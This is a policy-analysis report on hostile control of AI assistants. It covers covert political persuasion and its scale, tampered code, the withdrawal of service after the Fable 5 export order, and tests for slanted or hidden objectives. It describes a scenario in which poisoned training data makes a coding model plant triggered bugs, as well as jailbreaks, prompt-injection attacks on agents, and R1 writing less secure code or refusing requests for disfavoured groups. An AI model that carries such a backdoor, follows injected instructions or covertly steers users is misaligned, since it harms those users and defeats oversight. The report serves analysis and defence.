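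A controller might also want people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 14,779 British adults considered real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, it also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition by about 8 pence.

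Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a version of the chatbot changed people's attitudes and how many extra petition signatures it gathered. Attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. So a controller could mobilise one side of a dispute without changing the balance of opinion, and an official who watched only opinion polls would miss it. Fading effects also matter less here, because a person who has signed has already acted. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the result may not carry over to voting or protest.

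### Why concealment both weakens and protects a persuader

An open persuader can spend a whole conversation making the many claims that make these models effective, but a covert one has less room for them because it has to answer the user's question. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, is consistent with this. It compared models explicitly instructed to argue a side with the same kind of models giving ordinary information. The explicit instructions sharply increased persuasion. The ordinary conversations had no detectable effect, and the result was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had defined in advance as meaningful. This suggests that a model with a measurable political slant will not necessarily pass it on to its users.

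But people resist persuasion more when they expect it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their political party. This warning cut the persuasive effect by 28 per cent, and transcripts showed that people who read it argued back more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade also makes it less persuasive. One version of the disclosure showed people the chatbot's actual instructions on a card before the conversation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson about AI also gives some protection.

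A covert controller avoids this resistance until someone exposes the operation. After that, users may discount anything the assistant tells them about politics, even when it is true. But exposure is not a complete remedy. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, nearly three-quarters of the effect persisted despite the warning.

### From percentage points to people

Small percentages become large numbers when an assistant has many users. If 100 million people use it and their opinions shift by 1 percentage point, the calculation is:

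$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

A million more people now give the answer the controller wants. In a two-sided vote, the margin would change by up to two million, because each person who switches takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other.

The 1 point in this figure comes from an experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so it pushed some people towards the policy and others away from it. A real controller would push everyone in one direction, and many users would already agree. Arguing with them may gain nothing. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes experiments in which chatbots tried either to weaken people's views or to strengthen them. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could make anyone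 more confident. If half the users already hold the favoured opinion, only the other 50 million are open to persuasion, and the estimate falls from 1 million to 500,000.

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. Each row starts from 100 million users.

| Assumption | People whose answer changes |
|---|---|
| Every user shifts as the covert group did, by 1 point | 1,000,000 |
| Half already agree, so only the others can shift | 500,000 |
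| Half already agree, the steering stops, and 15 per cent of the effect remains ten months later | 75,000 |
| Half already agree, but the subject comes up five times as often and the effect grows in proportion | 2,500,000 |
| The true covert effect is zero, which the experiment cannot exclude | 0 |

Exposure is the assumption a controller can change most. The figure in the first row holds only if every user receives the slanted version and discusses the subject as often as the participants did. People who use the assistant only to write code would lower the figure. A controller could raise it by picking a subject in the news or having the assistant bring the subject up unprompted, though an assistant that keeps returning to one policy will attract attention, as Grok did in May 2025.

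The result could be higher or lower depending on how long the effects last and how long the steering continues. The 15 per cent in the table comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' open conversations, where 1.9 of 12.9 points remained. The effects of covert steering might fade faster or more slowly. If the steering continues, each new conversation could renew the effect, or people could stop responding after the first few. Multiplying eight weeks of results by six or seven to estimate a year's effect would therefore be a guess.

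The calculation also assumes that nobody contradicts the assistant. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models raised belief about as effectively as they lowered it, but later corrections reversed the increase. Users of a slanted assistant who also read newspapers, argue with relatives or try a rival assistant will receive some corrections without anyone organising them. Participants in the eight-week experiment presumably received some too, in which case the 1 point already reflects part of their effect.

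How much a shift of a million people matters depends on the decision at stake. It could decide a referendum that both sides expect to be close, but it would change nothing on a policy that 70 per cent of the public supports.

### Conditions that the experiments leave out

Eight weeks is short compared with the years for which many people will use an assistant. Nobody knows whether the effects accumulate over repeated conversations, which Hackenburg and colleagues list among the open questions. Someone who has relied on an assistant for years may trust it more than a participant trusts a chatbot supplied by researchers, or may have learned where it goes wrong.

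An assistant can also slant an answer without arguing for anything. It can leave out a fact, put one side's case first or choose a comparison that favours one conclusion, all while writing only true sentences. If people's opinions follow the claims they read, removing half of those claims should affect what they think. The experiments above measured models that added arguments, so they provide no estimate of that effect.

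Evidence about framing is limited. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested chatbots that appealed to people's values when discussing American defence spending. Slightly conservative participants moved towards supporting higher spending when the chatbot spoke of economic stability and national strength. When the chatbot favoured cuts, conservative participants were more likely to reject the framing or change the subject. A controller that misjudged its users could therefore push some of them away from the view it wanted to promote.

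The covert experiment concerned an economic policy, and the candidate experiments used open persuasion, so none of them tested covert steering for or against a candidate. Voters often have firm party loyalties, which should make them harder to sway on a candidate than on a technical economic question. But an election has a fixed date, so a controller needs the effect to last only until the vote.

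Undecided people might be easier to influence than the average user. Velez and colleagues' chatbot needed an existing view to argue against, so the experiment is a poor guide to people who have none. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure, and their models shifted participants' views substantially in both directions, but they used open argument rather than covert steering. If the same holds for covert steering, an average over all users would understate the effect on the group most likely to decide a close vote.

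The hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment is a population that relies on one assistant. A participant's friends, colleagues and newspapers are mostly unaffected by the experiment, so they dampen the assistant's influence. If most of a country used the same slanted assistant, a user's friends would hear the same version, and so might the journalist who would otherwise have corrected it. These sources would then partly repeat the slant. An experiment that randomly assigns individuals cannot measure this effect. Researchers would have to assign whole towns or countries, which would be hard to justify ethically.

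If chatbots weaken convictions more easily than they build them, a hostile state that controls one could aim to leave people unsure whom to believe, and may not need to persuade them of its own view. A yes-or-no survey question may barely detect such a change.

### The missing effect outside the laboratory

Sceptics point out that persuasive models have been on sale for some time and that elections look much as they did. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side. Republicans lost badly, and in key races polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points, the opposite of what effective Republican persuasion should have produced. A few campaigns had chatbots text voters. One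 of them reported that 1.7 per cent of the people it contacted replied and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three people for every thousand contacted.

Foreign governments have done no better, by this account. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models documented five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation reaches real audiences. Many such operations got no replies from anyone else, so they had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

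Tadepalli and Simon both attribute the gap to attention. Participants in an experiment have agreed to listen, while a voter can delete a text message unread. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by estimating separately whether people receive a message and whether they then accept it. Simon quotes its estimate that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 by traditional methods, which is a saving but not a dramatic one. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* likewise concludes from this work that the difficulty of getting many people to talk to political chatbots substantially limits the chatbots' influence.

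This is a strong argument about campaigns and troll farms, which have to find an audience, but the controller of a popular assistant already has one. Users come to the assistant with questions, and often with some trust in its answers. Tadepalli sets aside the case of an AI that controls a platform, and a hostile owner of an assistant is closer to that case than to a campaign sending unwanted texts. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related possibility that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive models, the companies that supply them could favor one side in a contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

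Such a controller still faces the attention problem, but in another form, because the user is present but may never mention politics. Velez and colleagues' small result is the best available evidence that this is a real obstacle, and it supports the sceptics more strongly than the midterms do.

Those who worry about covert influence reply that nobody would see it, and they are right that small effects would be hard to detect. A researcher needs about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1-point difference on an evenly split yes-or-no question, whereas an ordinary opinion poll has one or two thousand respondents. The polling error that Tadepalli cites was four times as large as the covert effect in the experiment, so the midterm results could not have revealed an effect of that size or ruled one out. A heavy defeat also does not prove that the advertisements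 failed, since Republicans might have lost by more without them.

The reply can explain the lack of evidence for a shift of 1 or 2 points, but not for one of 20, because polls would detect a shift that large on any subject they regularly cover. Someone who claims that covert steering is both powerful and invisible has to explain why opinion on those subjects has not jumped. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists known cases of misuse by state-linked actors who built false identities and extremist groups that used AI in recruitment, but notes that such examples do not show how effective the influence is.

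A company could run a much better test than outsiders can. Software firms commonly release an update to some users before others. If they choose those users at random, a survey of 40,000 people with the new version and 40,000 with the old one would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 1 percentage point in opinion. The test would detect only the effects of changes between the two versions, so it would miss a slant that had been present since the assistant's first release. It would also be limited to the subjects the survey covered.

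## Estimating the harm from tampered code and withdrawn service

Sabotaged code and withdrawn service do damage without changing anyone's opinions. Their harm should be easier to measure than the effects of persuasion because security holes and outages leave evidence, though evidence of a security hole may come too late to prevent the damage.

### How one tampered model causes many failures

Spies who sabotage software normally have to break into one system at a time. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an easier way in a scenario set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers poison the training data of a leading American coding model so that it adds subtle bugs only where it detects signs of American software, such as naming habits typical of federal contractors. It adds so few that the total number of bugs stays within the normal range for AI-written code. Banks, defence contractors and agencies install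 the code for nine months before anyone notices.

The danger comes from many organisations sharing one supplier. Suppose 1,000 organisations each face a 1 per cent chance per year that their coding tool puts an exploitable flaw into an important system. On average, ten of them will be affected each year, however many suppliers there are. But if they all use the same assistant, and tampering with it affects every customer, the failures are correlated, so each year there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 are affected and otherwise none is.

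| Arrangement | Average victims per year | Chance of 200 or more victims in one year | Chance of 1,000 victims in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated tools | 10 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Five assistants with 200 customers each | 10 | 4.9 per cent | 1 in 10 billion |
| One assistant for everyone | 10 | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |

The 4.9 per cent is the chance that at least one of five assistants fails, or $1 - 0.99^5$. Spreading customers over five suppliers therefore makes a large failure more likely than relying on one supplier does, but it makes a total failure almost impossible. The difference matters to a government because ten victims can borrow specialists from everybody else, which 1,000 victims at once cannot do.

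Real failures would fall between the rows. Some customers review generated code carefully, and a flaw does no harm until an attacker finds it and can reach the system. Whoever planted the flaws has an advantage because they know what to look for. They may also prefer fewer victims, since tampering with a narrow trigger is harder to discover.

Replacing the tampered assistant would not remove the code it had already written. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, every system updated during the nine months becomes suspect, and the victims have to rewrite years' worth of infrastructure because they cannot tell sound code from tampered code. Checking the code could cost more than the attacks did. An assistant that acts for its user can do damage faster, for example by changing the bank details on an invoice before paying it, but the organisation can look for such actions in its logs.

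### The CrowdStrike test of DeepSeek-R1

The American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike has published evidence that a widely available model, DeepSeek's open-weight R1, writes worse code for some people than for others (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). For the test, CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not affect the results.

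The study used 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security and varied only the system prompt, which told the model whom it was writing for. One version mentioned a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, another an organisation run by Uyghurs. There were 121 wordings, including a neutral one. Each model received every combination of task and wording five times, which made 30,250 requests per model. Another language model then scored each answer for vulnerabilities. On 85 answers that a person also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

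With the neutral prompt, R1 produced vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2 per cent. The rise of 8.2 percentage points is a relative increase of about 43 per cent, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure.

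The figure for Tibet is less precise than the number of requests suggests. Fifty tasks with five runs each give 250 answers per wording, so by a rough calculation the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points. The Tibet effect also seems to be the largest among the many wordings, and the largest of many noisy results usually overstates the true effect. Mistakes by the scoring model matter less, because random mistakes would tend to shrink a difference rather than create one. The general pattern across several sensitive terms is better supported than the 43 per cent figure.

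In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. R1 built a working site that stored passwords but never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. The flaws in a website for a football fan club were much milder.

R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, which Western models almost always fulfilled. Its reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, but its final answer was a one-line refusal. Since there was no outside filter, the refusals must have come from the model's weights.

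None of this establishes sabotage. CrowdStrike does not know the cause and considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It notes that Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that association may have affected its code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The flaws are equally dangerous to a programmer in Tibet whether or not they were deliberate, but the cause matters when assessing the threat because accidental flaws are not evidence of intent to do harm.

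An estimate of the harm from tampered code has to separate the flaws caused by tampering from those the model would produce anyway. If a model writes vulnerable code in 19 of 100 cases without interference, sabotage that adds one more is hard to distinguish from chance. An agency that accepts 10,000 pieces of code a year from R1 would get about 1,900 vulnerable ones at the neutral rate and 2,720 at the Tibet rate, so the trigger accounts for 820. If the agency catches nine in ten flaws before release, 82 of those remain. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how well the customer checks code from any source.

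### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest case of withdrawal so far is the US export order to Anthropic in June 2026. It covered two versions of the same model, which the company had released three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

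Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their findings reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

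Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed online.

The letter used an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department require one company to get a licence for a particular export without publishing a rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis uncertain. One regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere. The department had also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and someone who sends a question to Fable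 5 never receives the model itself. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the authority at least plausible and identifies the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" (Miami Herald), which left the company little time to argue. A senior Commerce official later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law required no such review (S&P Global, 2026).

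The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Another official, quoted by the privacy association IAPP, described the controls as a last resort after hours of pleading. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order kept little hacking ability from foreigners. The order took the models offline within hours, whether or not the government was right about the danger.

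The dispute ended by negotiation. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and more staff and computing power for joint research. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned worldwide. Anthropic and officials were then still discussing how to widen access to Mythos 5 for partners abroad.

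### How allies reacted

The order made no exception for allies. The restrictions reportedly applied even to the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too much on American providers (Gillies, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June because its teams had lost access.

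Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe, as quoted by Brookings. Politicians who agree on little else took up the same theme, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*).

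At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, President Macron of France led talks on supplying the most advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). The talks produced no visible result. The British defence institute RUSI judged in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the summit produced nothing conclusive and that European leaders were trying to join a conversation between the White House and one company.

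Their longer-term answer is to build alternatives. A group of British firms that includes BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and the European Commission has proposed to expand Europe's own computing infrastructure. Brookings counts 46 countries with public money in about 135 such projects. Many of these must have begun before June, so they are evidence that the worry existed before the cutoff made it worse. The count also doesn't measure whether any of the projects could replace Fable 5.

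### China's hold over its own models

Companies that switch to Chinese models to escape this risk may face it there too. In July 2026 China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Fortune (2026) reported that the talks covered both open and closed models.

The rules the ministry proposed on 16 October are narrower. They would control 23 AI technologies and cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they exempt anything already public and access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Open-source releases would get simplified licences. Public comment closed on 15 November, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the proposal.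 *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites a state media report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them abroad.

The American order cut off remote use of models that never left American companies' servers, while the Chinese draft would leave remote use alone and control the transfer of the technology itself. A foreign customer using a Chinese website would be exempt from the new controls. Beijing could end that service with a later order, but it could not recall a model already running on the customer's own machines. The exemption therefore favours the kind of access that leaves China with more power. It is unclear whether the ministry intends this, and the easy licences for open-source releases suggest it may not.

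Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University describes a slower form of withdrawal in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). A company that builds its software around Chinese open models expects them to keep improving and could "wake up one day" to find that China no longer provides the updates. Stanford HAI also cautions that the Chinese government's support for open models may not continue.

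### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that most international payments and data pass through a few hubs, because each newcomer gains by joining the hub that others already use. A state can use a hub against other countries if it has legal authority over the hub and institutions able to exercise that authority. It can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, has been used in both ways. American officials searched its records for terrorist financing after 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European and American pressure.

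A leading assistant that runs on its maker's servers fits much of this description. Training costs keep the number of suppliers small, and most of the best are American. The June order showed that the chokepoint works. Surveillance is possible in principle, since Anthropic was keeping customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. A government that could demand such records would learn what foreign companies and ministries were working on.

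Leverage over another country means being able to get it to do something it would otherwise refuse, and the ability to harm it is not enough by itself. In June, the US government asked its allies for nothing, and their users could fall back on Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 or on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The order also affected American customers, and a threat that so badly harms the country making it is hard to sustain. The order did give the government leverage over Anthropic, which within three weeks had changed its safeguards and promised closer cooperation.

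A later order could be more selective. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, the company could cut off one country and leave the rest connected, which would make a threat against that country easier to carry out and more believable. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. The events of June support this for selective controls, since Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. But they count against it as a general rule, because a model that runs only on company servers is easy to switch off.

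No government can withdraw an open-weight model that another country already runs on its own machines. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and Singapore's national AI programme builds on it, as RUSI notes. China retains some influence over these users through updates, but how much depends on what they use the model for. A model can sort invoices for years without an update, but one that defends a network against newer attacking models may soon be inadequate. China's influence also shrinks if a developer in another country publishes a better model. Large models need advanced chips, so a country that downloads a model but rents computers abroad to run it still depends on a foreign supplier.

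Using a chokepoint also encourages people to find ways around it. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) warned that restrictions could hurt the whole American industry, whose valuations assume customers worldwide. Five Democratic senators argued in August that unpredictable orders push customers towards Chinese models. Bresnick agreed that unpredictability adds to the problem, but thought customers were switching mainly because of price and the freedom to adapt a downloaded model. If he is right, steadier American policy would slow the switch but not stop it.

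### Measuring dependence

A reviewer can begin with market share, but should count it by country as well as by company. Suppose three American assistants have 40, 30 and 20 per cent of a country's use and a Chinese one has 10. A common measure of concentration adds the squares of the shares, so that 1 means a single supplier:

$$0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.30$$

By company, the market looks moderately diverse. But one government can give orders to all three American firms, and they then count as a single supplier with 90 per cent:

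$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

The lower figure applies to a breakdown at one company, and the higher figure to a government order. The distinction mattered in practice in June, when the Trump administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved organisations at first.

Market shares based on downloads or subscriptions can be misleading, because many people use a model without knowing it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers to look for sales platforms, code tools and automated agents that call the affected models indirectly. A ministry might find that its translation service and help desk run on the same model, even though they come from different vendors.

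Switching time is how long users need to get an acceptable replacement working. Redirecting requests to another model may take an afternoon, but getting permission to do so often takes longer. Greenberg Traurig lists data-handling limits, promises to customers, validation procedures and sector regulations among the things a company may have to check first.

The quality of the substitute determines what users lose after they have switched. For a cutoff that lasts longer than the switch takes, a simple estimate of the loss is:

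$$L = s\,[\,T + g\,(D - T)\,]$$

Here $s$ is the share of an office's work that relies on the assistant, $T$ is the switching time in days, $D$ is the length of the cutoff in days, and $g$ is the fraction of the assistant's value that the substitute does not provide. The loss $L$ is measured in days of the office's whole output. The formula assumes that the dependent work stops until the switch is complete. If the cutoff ends before then, the loss is $s \times D$.

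A hypothetical translation office relies on an assistant for 90 per cent of its work but can switch to a replacement in a day. A hypothetical benefits office relies on one for only 20 per cent of its work but needs 120 days to revalidate a replacement. Each office's replacement is 5 per cent worse than the original.

| | 18-day cutoff | 180-day cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Translation office | 1.7 days of output | 9.0 days of output |
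| Benefits office | 3.6 days of output | 24.6 days of output |

The benefits office uses the assistant far less than the other office but loses more than twice as much in each case. Ranking the two offices by how many staff use AI would therefore put them in the wrong order by harm.

Written estimates of switching time are usually guesses, so the reviewer should ask for a drill in which an office turns its assistant off and works with the replacement for a day. The law firm Baker McKenzie suggests a tabletop version of this drill, along with contracts for several models and an open-weight model in reserve. A reserve model reduces $T$ only if the office has already installed it, tested it on its own work and obtained permission to use it.

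Even a successful drill can give an overly optimistic result, because only one office switches that day. After a national cutoff, every customer would turn to the same few substitutes at once, and the suppliers might not have enough computers to serve them all. The reviewer therefore also has to ask those suppliers how much spare capacity they have and which customers they would serve first.

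## Testing an assistant for slanted or hidden objectives

Officials have to test the assistant itself to find out whether someone has altered what it tells people or does for them, because a drill only shows how much an office depends on it. Visible slant is much easier to find than a hidden objective, because it appears in ordinary answers to anyone who asks the right questions. For that reason, Banerjee and Aarne rank systematic ideological bias as the least worrying kind of model subversion. A model with a hidden objective behaves normally until a particular situation arises.

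### Matched questions

To measure slant, a tester changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. The tester might ask a model for a flyer criticising the leader of Japan and then for the same flyer about the leader of China, put the same question to two models, or ask one model the same question in two languages. A model's answers vary partly at random, so the tester repeats each request many times, always in a new conversation.

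A difference in refusals between models can still mislead, because some models refuse many requests of every kind. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) accounts for this by giving four Chinese and four American models 58 harmful political requests and 58 non-political ones of similar severity. To use invented figures, suppose the Chinese models refuse 40 per cent of the political requests and 25 per cent of the others, while the American models refuse 20 and 15 per cent. The gap between the two groups is then 20 points on the political requests and 10 points on the non-political ones, so only the extra 10 points are specific to politics.

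With eight models, nobody can be very sure of such a result. Eight models can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so even if the division into Chinese and American models gives the largest gap of all, a random division would have a one in 70 chance of giving a gap that large. Testing more models would lower that chance, but asking the same eight models more questions would not.

### Refusals and party narratives in Chinese models

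In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading party talking points in 5 per cent of English answers and 12 per cent of Chinese ones. The American models did so in 2 to 3 per cent of answers.

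CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American models to sell. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The results may still be accurate, but an allied government choosing between suppliers has good reason to repeat the test itself.

CAISI's next censorship results, in December 2025, covered Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI measured censorship with a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of party talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. For example, an answer that agrees with one of the four talking points listed for a question scores 25 per cent. Kimi scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warns that these scores are not comparable with its earlier ones, because it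 had since added questions and talking points. The difference between Kimi's 26 per cent and V3.1's 12 per cent is therefore not evidence that Chinese models were becoming more censored.

Later government evaluations have focused on other subjects. CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered capability, hacking and safeguards, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered hacking. The censorship scores above are therefore for models that their makers have since replaced.

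The same evaluations test whether an outsider can take over an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email. In 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow such instructions. A year later, GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known attack that CAISI tried, although attacks that CAISI developed specially still worked on it more easily than on the American closed models. This weakness can change within a year, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to it.

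Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, measured how often nine models refused to answer 145 questions about Chinese politics, each asked 100 times. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so DeepSeek's rate is the most useful one today.

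Users are less likely to notice a wrong answer than a refusal. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers lacked the key facts altogether, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. When asked about internet censorship, a Chinese model left out the Great Firewall and wrote that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. BaiChuan refused most often but was completely wrong only 8 per cent of the time, so a tester who counted only errors would have placed it among the American models.

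Pan and Xu chose mostly questions that censors care about, so their rates do not describe everyday use. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used material from Wikipedia articles and recorded much lower rates. DeepSeek refused 2.5 per cent in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused more often overall, at 3.9 per cent, but DeepSeek's refusals clustered on subjects such as freedom of speech in China and the political persecution of intellectuals. An official should therefore ask for refusal rates by topic rather than rely on a single overall figure.

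### Slant in American models

Chinese state media also affect models made in the United States. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude Opus (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). If language made no difference, these figures would be close to 50.

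The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries, the models tended to describe the governments of countries with less press freedom more favourably when asked in the country's main language than in English.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found a different kind of slant in July 2026. The Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked ten models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. It grouped the targets by how far each country restricts speech.

 

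The Board sent every request from Australia, but on average the models refused 34 per cent of requests about restrictive countries and 14 per cent of requests about permissive ones. The models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against Donald Trump, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for critical material about any country.

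Slant also appears on subjects unrelated to censorship. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and rated how positive each description was. The ratings differed between regions and languages, but American models also differed among themselves on progressive values. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave models more than 400 international crises to resolve. DeepSeek's preferences were more hawkish than GPT-4o's and resembled those of Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 8B and the Chinese model Qwen2.

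These comparisons measure how far models differ from one another but provide no neutral answer to judge them against. An official who uses American models as the baseline will therefore treat any slant those models share as neutral.

### One answer, several possible causes

If an assistant declines to discuss a protest that the Chinese government suppressed, the user sees the same refusal whatever the cause. The training data may contain little about the protest, or mostly the official account. The developer may have trained the model to refuse because the law requires it. Or someone may have added a line to the system prompt, as an xAI employee did to Grok in February 2025.

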